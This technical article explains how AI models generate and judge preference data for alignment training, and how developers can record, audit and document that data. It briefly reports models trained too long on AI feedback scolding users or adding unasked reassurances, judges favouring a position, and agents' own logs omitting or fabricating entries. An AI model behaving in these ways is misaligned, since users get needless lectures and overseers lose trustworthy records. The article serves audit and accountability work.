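# Documenting the Origins of Alignment Training Data That No Human Wrote

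## How AI models produce the preference data used to train other models

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further on examples of how an assistant should behave. Much of this later training uses comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same request with the better one marked. Until about 2022, people chose the better answer in nearly all of these comparisons, but AI models now make a large share of the choices and often write the requests and answers too.

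The change from human to machine labels matters to anyone who has to explain where a model's behaviour came from. A human label comes from a worker following written instructions, while a machine label comes from a particular version of a model, run with a particular prompt and settings. If the developer didn't log these details at the time, nobody may be able to recover them. The provenance of a piece of data is its documented origin and everything done to it since.

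### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) includes a worked example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer recommends an app for the job, and the other calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Labelling the second answer as better would turn the example into a preference pair, but the pair would not record why the judge preferred that answer. A judge who cared about privacy, one who cared about the law and one who liked a firmer tone would all have chosen the same label.

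Preference data is synthetic when AI models produced both the answers and the label. The generator is the model that writes the prompts or answers, and the judge is the model that decides which answer is better.

Developers turn pairs into behaviour by two main routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

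$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 0, the first has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels well. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model generates new answers and the reward model scores them. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

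Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may diverge from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with larger steps on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Because the probability of an answer is the product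 of the probabilities of all its words, an update can reinforce anything that distinguishes the winner, including its length and phrasing, whether or not it affected the judge's choice.

### Three ways to do without human labels

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built the first well-known system. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335. The helpful model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. This set was the constitution, a written list of principles for a generator or judge to follow. Training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful model.

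The milder model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the answers as options A and B. One principle asked which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge assigned to A and B as the label, which preserved how close each judgment was. This gave 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. They added 135,296 human-labeled comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the whole set and finished with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the result at least as harmless as models trained on human harm labels. With too much of this training, however, the model began to scold or to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

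Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and machine labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They kept the prompts and answers from existing datasets of human preferences and had a general-purpose model, PaLM 2 Large, act as the judge and label the pairs afresh. This is the simplest form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace people's as training data. The judge's prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and the two candidates, and the researchers recorded the probability of its answering "1" or "2". Because judges tend to favour a candidate for its position in the list, the team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

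Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline that had no preference training. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference between the two models was statistically significant. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers rated harmless against 76% for the human-feedback model. These experiments covered only small models and three tasks. The team also had the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model, and this worked at least as well. This method makes record-keeping harder because it produces no preference dataset, only scores that are lost unless someone decides to save them.

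In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. A fixed model wrote new prompts. For each prompt, the model in training wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and discarded ties. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced a second version of the model, which generated 6,942 pairs to train a third. Across the three versions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%.

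The loop is less dependable than it looks from those numbers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, found that self-rewarding training improves a model only while the model judges its own answers accurately enough. Below an accuracy threshold that varies with the model and the task, errors compound and quality can collapse.

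### What developers do in 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, though it has replaced the list of 16 principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 post introducing the current version, Claude uses the document to construct synthetic training data. This data includes material that helps the model learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Claude thus both generates and judges responses for training later versions of Claude. The post does not specify how much data Claude produced, which versions produced it, or what share of the rankings people checked.

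Researchers outside the company have published similar instructions. The judge prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) contains Claude's entire constitution, followed by instructions to explain in two or three sentences which candidate is best under its principles and then give that candidate's number. Several models can share the work. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents describing a constitution's rules, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which the rules applied, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered them. After the researchers filtered the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reward in a final round of reinforcement learning.

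According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in the open dataset UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o rated the 270,000 in the open mixture behind Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. For part of the data for a later Ai2 model, no model or person compared the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers took the preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B, a fairly capable open-weight model, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The labels in such pairs depend on which model wrote each answer, so a dataset that didn't record this would omit the reason for its labels.

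Cost drives much of the use of AI models to produce preference data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs on helpfulness, using an 8-billion-parameter model to generate responses and a larger model to judge each pair 32 times. Each pair cost about one cent, or two cents for summaries, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. At every budget where they tried both, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. On helpfulness, human data matched synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained. A language model also evaluated these results, although on a small sample it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other.

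People still produce some preference data, and Lambert's continually updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that frontier laboratories still treat this human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are consistent but more biased. Lambert also describes a shift from general principles towards rubrics, which are checklists that a model often writes for each prompt and a judge then applies. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in technical reports on four Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often only partly document the practice.

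### Whether the data has "no human author"

The phrase "no human wrote" is accurate for a single preference pair but misleading for a dataset, because people make decisions throughout its production. In 2022, people at Anthropic wrote the 16 principles by what they described as an ad hoc process. People also supply the seed prompts that models use to produce more prompts. They choose the generator and the judge, and in the Olmo 3 method that choice determines every label in advance. They also write the filters, which can reshape a dataset without adding any text.

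The generator also learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because of the role of human text in its training. Even the "fully synthetic" corpus presented in *It's All Training* (2026) derives from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The constitution that guides the judge is not purely human work either, since its author list includes "several Claude models".

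For documentation purposes, a person counts as a pair's author only if they decided what its answers say or which one wins. The writer of a principle decided neither. The principle was drawn at random from a set of 16, and a judge model applied it to answers the writer never saw, which would have been different on a second run. The engineer who chose the judge did not decide its votes. In the data of Banerjee and colleagues, an average of 8% of the judge's votes on helpfulness went against its own majority, so some labels could have flipped on another run. The person who wrote a filter decided only what to discard, and a Wikipedia editor whose sentence helped train the generator had no part in the comparison.

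A developer with 180,000 comparisons reads a sample at most, so it is not their author in the way that a film director, who watches the takes and chooses among them, is the author of a film. If an auditor asks why one answer beat another, the developer can honestly offer only the general rule and a guess. The developer is still answerable for the dataset because it designed the process and decided to train on the output. If a reviewer rewrites an answer or overrules a label, that part of the pair does have a human author.

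Models also wrote part of the older preference data that is usually considered human. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose between answers that a model had written, and they often wrote the prompts. With AI feedback, a model makes the choice instead.

### Origin, content and effect

Discussions of synthetic data often conflate three questions: where the data came from, what it contains, and how it affects a model trained on it. Records of the process can show where the data came from. Determining what it contains requires reading the pairs and analysing the labels, for instance by trying to recover the principles that would explain them. Only training a model on the data and testing that model can establish its effect.

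In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh traced such switches through three open training pipelines by having the model from each stage choose from the same short lists. At the DPO stage, the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. Someone reading the preference data for commercial bias would have missed this effect, because a search of 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs for requests for brand advice found only three in which the preferred answer named the recommended brand and one in which the rejected answer did.

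Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the models used as judges. In Tülu 3, where GPT-4o did all the rating, DPO moved the model's choices about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o itself recommends. The evidence is thin. The uncertainty interval runs from 2 to 14 points, Parikh had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data, and the search could not rule out indirect associations in the text. If Parikh is right, the judge's name was a better clue to the effect than the text of the preference pairs.

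Knowing where preference data came from does not establish how the judge model applied its instructions or how the data will affect the model trained on it. A developer can publish the constitution and name the judge without knowing how the judge applied the constitution in a hard case, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document. The effect of a dataset can also vary with the model and the amount of data used. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on growing amounts of the same synthetic helpfulness data, two levelled off and the third, Olmo 3 7B, got worse at the largest amount.

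## What to record while the data is being generated

A generation record is the stored log of the models, instructions, settings and filters that produced a synthetic dataset. The developer has to write it while the pipeline is running. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, illustrate why with two possible histories of one training item. In the first, source A produced the item. In the second, source B produced an identical item and someone later labeled it as A's. Both histories leave the same files, so no analysis of the files can distinguish them. A "generated from" link saved at the moment of generation would show which source produced the item.

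### The fields of the record

The table lists the entries that a record of preference data needs and the question each one answers later.

| What to store | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint or dated release of the generator and the judge, with the time of each call | Which models wrote and judged this pair, and can anyone still run them? |
| Complete instructions sent to each model, including any worked examples | What did the developer ask the judge to reward? |
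| Version and text of the constitution, and the principle used in each judgement | Did the judge apply the current rule or an older one? |
| Seed prompts, their source and the rule for choosing them | Why does the dataset cover these requests and not others? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, length limit and random seed | Do the two answers differ because of the model or because of the settings? |
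| Order in which the judge saw the answers | Did the judge favour whichever answer came first? |
| Raw judgements: every vote, probability and written explanation | How close was the decision? |
| Filters and rewrites, with their code version, thresholds and scores | Why did this pair survive, and is its winning answer the original one? |
| Discarded items, each with a reason | How did selection change the mix? |
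| Approvals, with name, date, reason and scope | Who accepted this step, and on what grounds? |

A model's name in a pipeline may not show which model generated the data. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from NVIDIA in which a pipeline refers to each model by an alias. An engineer can point the alias at a different server without changing the prompts, so a record containing only the alias would identify the model's role but not the model itself. The paper's list of things to keep includes model versions "where available". The developer can store a fingerprint of the weights file for an open-weight model, but the release name and the time of the call may be all that can be recorded for a model behind a company's interface.

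When a judge model is given only part of a constitution, each label's record should include which part it was given, along with the constitution's version number. Anthropic's 2022 judge was given one randomly drawn principle at a time, so explaining a label requires knowing which principle was drawn.

Sampling settings can determine which answer in a preference pair is labeled as preferred. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that can build these pairs in two passes. A model first writes the preferred answer, then writes the rejected one at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. The pipeline labels the second answer as rejected because of how it was produced, before any judge has compared the two.

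Raw judgements matter because the label doesn't show how close the vote was. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair, and a pair that wins 17 votes gets the same label as one that wins all 32.

Some filters also change the text. If a preferred answer scores too low, CuratorKIT can use the generator to revise the answer's weakest quality, then replace it in the pair with the new version and leave the rejected answer unchanged. A record that named only the original prompt would misstate where the preferred answer came from.

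The library keeps a fairly good record of all this. Every item carries a list of the steps it has been through, and each step adds its name, version, time, a fingerprint of the configuration and free-form notes. A step that drops an item must record a reason, and the developers treat a silent drop as a bug. Each run also writes a manifest with counts for every stage, a readable summary, a file of rejected items and a list of file fingerprints. With preference data, a configuration's fingerprint is useful only to someone who also kept the configuration, and a developer who wants the judge's reasoning has to save it separately, because the library strips out the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

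*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for recording approvals. It would put human decisions in the same log as the technical events, in three forms: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, such as a statement that the developer holds the right licences. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any conditions. For a preference dataset, someone would sign off on the constitution's version, the choice of judge and the filter thresholds.

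### A dataset of 50,000 prompts

Suppose a developer wants preference data about risky requests. A generator writes two answers to each of 50,000 prompts, for a total of 100,000 answers. A judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 100,000 judgements. The two verdicts disagree for 12% of the pairs, so the developer drops those 6,000 pairs and keeps 44,000. A quality filter removes another 4,000, leaving 40,000 for training.

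In some of these pairs the winning answer is a refusal.

| Stage | Pairs | Pairs won by a refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the consistency check | 44,000 | 8,800 | 20% |
| Removed by the quality filter | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Kept for training | 40,000 | 5,800 | 14.5% |

The filter removed 34% of the pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal and under 3% of the others, so it was twelve times as likely to remove a refusal pair. This could have happened unintentionally. Refusals tend to be short, so a minimum length would exclude many of them. A judge that scores answers for depth, one of the seven qualities available in CuratorKIT's filter, might do the same.

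Other filters remove refusals on purpose. To collect examples of unsafe text, *AprielGuard* (2025) used a model judge and keyword checks to discard every case in which the generator refused or gave a safe reply. That was sensible for its purpose, but the same rule in a preference pipeline would remove the examples that teach a model when to decline.

An auditor who has only the 40,000 final pairs can see that refusals win 14.5% of the time, but not whether the cause is a permissive judge, mild prompts or the filter. Knowing that there were 44,000 pairs before filtering helps only a little. Refusals could have won as few as 13.2% of those pairs, if the filter removed no refusal wins, or as many as 22.3%, if it removed nothing else. An auditor who also has the discarded pairs can count the refusal wins and find that refusals won 20% of the time before filtering.

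Real pipelines can discard far more than this one. Greco and colleagues report keeping 96,500 of 300,000 candidate database queries. If a fifth of the kept queries had some trait, then from the totals alone, its share before filtering could have been anywhere from 6% to 74%. The team recommends checking the mix again after every filter, and found that looking at rejected examples was often the fastest way to learn why a dataset had changed between versions.

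The 6,000 pairs with inconsistent verdicts belong in the record too. In each, the judge chose the same position twice, whether first or second. The raw votes would reveal a general lean towards one position and show whether the inconsistent pairs cluster on a particular kind of request. If most of them concern medication doses, for example, the finished dataset is short of examples on a subject where the judge was unsure and a human reviewer would have been most useful.

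The developer may have wanted the fall from 20% to 14.5%, to get a model that refuses less. The discarded pairs show that the filter caused the fall. The approval entry should show whether the people who accepted the filter knew about the fall at the time.

### Making later changes visible

A record is less useful if its owner can edit it after a complaint without anyone noticing. The basic protection is a hash, the fingerprint mentioned above, which is a short string computed from a file of any length. Changing a single label in the 40,000 pairs would produce a different string, so anyone who noted the original hash can check years later whether the file has been changed.

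A manifest extends this to a whole dataset by listing its files with their hashes and counts. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this list.

An append-only log protects a sequence of events. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

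$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 501, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that works this way. It registers datasets, records training and evaluation events through an add-on to a common training framework, and lets managers enter approvals from the command line. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. This proof of concept shows that such a log can fit into ordinary workflows with few code changes. The team illustrated it with two scenarios, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, and left field experiments with developers and auditors to later research. The library's dataset entries cover the version, origin, row count and a summary of the processing, which is too coarse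 for preference data because the interesting facts are about individual pairs.

Detection works well against tampering by an outsider. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on ten-entry logs in which the researchers changed a field, deleted an entry, swapped two entries, inserted a random hash, or forged an entry and adjusted the next one to match. They tried each method 100 times, and the checker caught all 500 attempts. But these logs used a secret key that the attacker in the test did not have, whereas the developer of a dataset normally does.

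*AuditWeave* (2026) notes that whoever controls the storage could still change a record and recompute the entire chain. The remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to somebody else. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out an internet standard for doing so. The developer signs a statement and submits it to an outside service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. This commits the developer to one version of events from that date. In the example, a developer who had registered a manifest of the 4,000 discarded pairs could not later swap in a more flattering set.

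These measures protect an entry only after it is written. If the pipeline sent the pairs to a cheap judge while the log named an expensive one, every hash, signature and receipt would still verify. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it.

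According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), an auditable claim must specify in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, a single split verdict would contradict the claim that the preferred response won in both orders in all 40,000 pairs under version 3 of the constitution. If the log shows no split verdicts, supporting the claim still requires evidence that the log captured every judgement, and without that evidence the claim is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues prove, within a formal model, that an agent's own log, however well signed, cannot provide this evidence for a claim about every action the agent took, so such a claim needs a second record that the agent did not write.

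In *Hearsay* (2026), for example, a separate process that the audited software can't control logs every request to the model and every reply, chains the entries by hash, and has a public service timestamp the latest one. A program then compares this log with the software's own record. Entries found only in the log were omitted from the software's record, and entries found only in the software's record were fabricated or rewritten.

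Both papers concern agents, but the method should also work for data pipelines, which have to call models too. In the example, a gateway run by another team would hold 100,000 answers and 100,000 judgements, so a generation record with fewer would be incomplete. The gateway would not record the quality filter if the filter were ordinary code that called no model, but comparing the gateway's ledger with the final file would still show that 10,000 pairs were missing. Having another team in the same company run the gateway is better than nothing, but the evidence would be stronger if an outside body ran it.

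### How records fail in practice

Chang and Zhu are among the few to have audited a real generation pipeline, one that produces synthetic Japanese speech of care workers handing over to the next shift. Models expand hand-written scenarios into notes, checklists of facts and spoken dialogue. Another model checks the dialogue, and speech software reads it aloud in several voices. Chang and Zhu audited 113 recordings, about an hour and a half of audio, in five passes. They checked that every item had its required fields, matched texts to recordings, sorted the quality signals by what had produced them, tested the manifests for errors and overlaps, and listed what the records contained about generation, access and licences.

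Chang and Zhu could trace the data forward from the manifest to a model's outputs, but not back to the exact system that had written it. All 113 recordings linked to their transcripts and checklists, no scenario appeared in both the training and the test data, and two training runs could each be traced to the same 182 items. However, the generator was identified only by a floating alias, which can refer to different versions of a model at different times. The recordings were not labeled with the speech software or the code that produced them, and the prompt for the checking model had no version number.

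Most of this applies to text pipelines too, since they use the same aliases, prompts, scenarios and manifests and can lose track of them in the same way. The advice to mark every link by type, such as "generated from", "selected into" or "reviewed as", also applies, as does the advice to keep different quality signals apart. A keyword match for refusals, a judge's score and a human correction mean different things, and a single "quality" column would mix them up. Text data doesn't need the fields for voices and speech software, but preference data needs fields for the pairing of the answers, the order of presentation and the votes, none of which a speech dataset of this kind has. One small private pipeline is enough to show that such gaps occur, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

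Prompt edits are easy to overlook because they seem minor. Suppose an engineer adds "prefer the more cautious answer" to the judge's prompt after 60,000 of the 100,000 judgements. The dataset now contains two sets of labels made under different rules, but the final file looks uniform. Storing a hash of the full prompt with every judgement would show which labels were made with the same prompt, and it adds almost no overhead.

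Providers also retire models. An exact release name still identifies a retired judge, but nobody can query it any more. Parikh's reliance on a later release of GPT-4o in the brand study is a version of this problem. A developer who expects a model to be retired can ask it a fixed set of test questions first and save the replies. If the model's weights are open, keeping a copy of them is simpler.

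Even a model that remains available may not give the same answer to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one request to an open-weight model 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers, even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The cause was server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding errors can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

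The researchers rewrote the calculations so that load no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which also accepts a random seed for each request so that answers sampled at higher temperatures can be repeated. A developer who runs the model on its own servers and accepts the delay can therefore repeat outputs exactly. Anyone who relies on another company's service should treat the saved outputs as the evidence and the settings as an explanation of them, because an auditor who later re-runs the judge can expect similar but not identical results.

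Some records don't identify the model that generated synthetic text taken from existing datasets. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a model that screens for attacks on AI systems, has 464,092 rows. Its developers generated 5,300 of them with a language model and can account for those. About 38,000 other synthetic rows, roughly seven times as many, came from existing datasets, and the paper does not identify what generated them.

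Naming the generator records only part of a dataset's lineage, the chain of earlier datasets and models from which it was derived. The record usually stops at a commercial model whose training data is secret. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training on such a model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources to the first. The developer can't fill this gap alone, but it can enter "unknown" in the field, as Chang and Zhu advise for any missing component, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a default value.

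### Storage and secrecy

A complete record need not take much storage. If each answer in the example takes up two kilobytes, all 100,000 take up 200 megabytes. The judge's instructions could take up more, since copying a 150-kilobyte constitution into each of 100,000 judgements would fill 15 gigabytes. But the developer can store the constitution once and give each judgement a 64-character hash that points to it, which adds only 6.4 megabytes in total. Logging need not slow the work much. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for under a millisecond per event, which would add less than four minutes to the example's 200,000 answers and judgements.

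Keeping full records gets harder when a judge scores answers continuously during training, or when the items are long transcripts of agents at work. Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to generate millions of entries, and people need to be able to search them. A developer who cannot keep every discarded item should keep exact counts and a random sample. In the example, a sample of 400 from the 4,000 pairs that were filtered out would put the share of refusals among them at 75%, give or take about four points. That is precise enough to estimate the share of refusals before filtering to within half a point of the true 20%.

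Ojewale and colleagues also advise logging metadata rather than raw text, to protect privacy. This makes sense for seed prompts taken from real users, but less so for machine-written answers, which may contain no personal details and whose text is what an auditor most needs. Where personal data does appear, the developer can store the text outside the log and record only its hash, so that the text can be deleted without breaking the chain.

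Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. Judge prompts and filter thresholds may be among the things a developer least wants competitors to see. Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing signed pointers, each containing a reference to an entry, a few harmless fields and hashes of the rest. The standard from Birkholz and colleagues likewise allows a developer to register an encrypted statement. An outsider could still uncover a short hashed field, such as the judge's name, by hashing every likely value and looking for a match, so the developer should add a long random string to the field before hashing it and keep that string private.

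These methods let a company record everything and show the public very little, disclosing only what it chooses in a datasheet or model card. The company still has some reason to keep a thin record, because a file can leak and a court can order the company to produce it. Outsiders can learn little from the hash of a secret file except that the company has not changed the file. To find out that the filter removed 3,000 refusals, they would need permission to read the record itself.

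## Writing datasheets and model cards for data without human authors

A full generation record is usually too long and too sensitive to publish, so outsiders see a shorter document. Developers write this document in formats that date from when people labelled nearly all preference data.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits and test results. The datasheet it proposes is a list of questions in seven groups, covering why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers. Creators are supposed to read them all before collecting any data and to write the answers themselves, because they benefit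 mainly from having to think about their choices.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the companion format for trained models. A model card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections, mostly about how well the model works for different groups of people. The training data section comes with a warning that it "may not be possible to provide in practice", and developers with proprietary data can give basic statistics instead. Frontier developers now publish much longer system cards, but these still contain far more about tests than about data.

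In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) adapted the datasheet for use across a large company. They worked with 12 teams at Google on 22 cards over two years, and settled on a template of 31 themes. Several of the themes suit synthetic data fairly well, including upstream sources, filtering criteria, the labelling process and instructions to labellers.

None of these formats was designed to serve as a generation record. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or proving what a dataset contains. But they expect creators to adapt the questions, and others have done so. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes a few extra questions about security, arguing that the datasheet already covers most of what is needed. Datasheets for synthetic preference data need a similar extension, and some care with questions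 that no longer fit.

### Sorting the questions

Many of the original questions work well unchanged. One is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and how the creators chose the sample, and the answer is the natural place to describe discarded pairs. Another is whether they saved the raw data, which for preference data would include every vote by the judge. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the dataset relies on external resources that might change or disappear, such as websites and tweets. A judge model on another company's servers is also such a resource. The question about third-party restrictions matters too, since some AI providers forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

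The questions about people are harder to answer. Creators are supposed to explain who collected the data (such as students, crowdworkers or contractors) and how much they earned. If the data relates to people, creators must also explain whether those people knew about the collection, consented to it and could later withdraw that consent. Most of these questions don't apply to a pair that one model wrote and another judged.

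The datasheet lets creators skip blocks of questions if the dataset does not relate to people, and a developer of synthetic data might skip them without checking the seed prompts. The open preference dataset UltraFeedback, for example, includes 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Questions about notice and consent still apply to those people, and the question about pay still applies to anyone who wrote seed prompts or checked a sample of the labels.

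The datasheet has no question about which model judged the answers, which constitution it followed or how its scores became a label. A careful developer could include these details under "mechanisms or procedures", but the suggested answers there include software interfaces, so writing only "we used an API" would also answer the question.

Documentation for data labelled by a model can adapt what is recorded about human labellers. Mitchell and colleagues wanted data documentation to cover who the annotators were, what instructions they received and how often they agreed. Gebru and colleagues note that a labeller's native language can matter for text. The corresponding facts about a judge model are its exact release, its full prompt and constitution, and how often its verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

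### Changed entries for the example dataset

In the earlier example, a developer built preference data from 50,000 prompts about risky requests. Suppose users of the developer's chatbot wrote 2,000 of those prompts and the generator wrote the rest. The changed entries might look like this, with invented names and dates.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote the prompts and answers? | Model G, release of 3 March 2026, wrote 48,000 prompts and all 100,000 answers. Chatbot users wrote the other 2,000 prompts. |
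| Who or what chose the preferred answers, and under what instructions? | Model J, release of 20 April 2026, compared each pair in both orders under version 3 of the constitution. An appendix contains the full judge prompt. |
| How reliable are the labels? | The judge's two verdicts disagreed for 12% of pairs. Employees checked 500 of the final labels and agreed with 430. |
| Is the dataset a sample of a larger set? | Yes. It contains 40,000 of 50,000 pairs. The developer dropped 6,000 because the verdicts disagreed and 4,000 because they failed a quality filter. |
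| How did selection change the contents? | Refusals won 20% of pairs before the quality filter and 14.5% after it. |
| Did the developer keep the raw data? | Yes. The generation record includes the discarded pairs and all 100,000 judgements. Auditors can request access. |
| Does the dataset depend on outside resources? | Another company hosts Model J and may retire it. The developer has saved its replies to 300 test questions. |
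| Did people consent? | The users who wrote the 2,000 prompts had agreed to their use in training. The question does not apply to the rest of the text. |
| What is the dataset unsuitable for? | Deciding how often a model should refuse. The quality filter lowered the refusal rate, and nobody chose the final figure. |

A script could copy most of this from the generation record. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because it would remove the reason to reflect. Pushkarna and colleagues found that automation often makes operational facts and statistics more accurate, but that the reasons behind a choice are difficult to automate and are the hardest part for teams to write down. In the example, a script could report that the refusal rate fell to 14.5%, but a person would have to explain why the developer accepted the fall.

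Reporting a number without explanation can still start a useful discussion. One Google team's card for a set of labelled photographs showed that nearly 40% of the labels for a person's apparent age were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable, so they asked what the labellers had counted as unknown. The 12% disagreement rate in the example should lead reviewers to ask similar questions about which requests were difficult for the judge.

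The card for a model trained on this dataset can be much shorter. It should give the share of preference data that models produced, the names and releases of the generator and judge, and a link to the datasheet or at least its hash. Secrecy doesn't fully excuse leaving these out, since a developer who keeps its preference pairs private can still publish the constitution and name the judge. One of the two sample cards from Mitchell and colleagues describes a commercial classifier that detects toxic comments. Its training data was proprietary, but the card still explains that the comments came from forums such as those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, that crowdworkers labelled them, and the definition of "toxic" they used.

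### What developers have published

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a small academic team can document. It lists the six public datasets that supplied its 63,967 prompts and explains how the team sampled each one. It also names the 17 models that wrote answers, four of which were chosen at random for each prompt. Each answer followed a randomly drawn principle, such as one encouraging honesty. The team wrote the first principles by hand and had GPT-4 write more.

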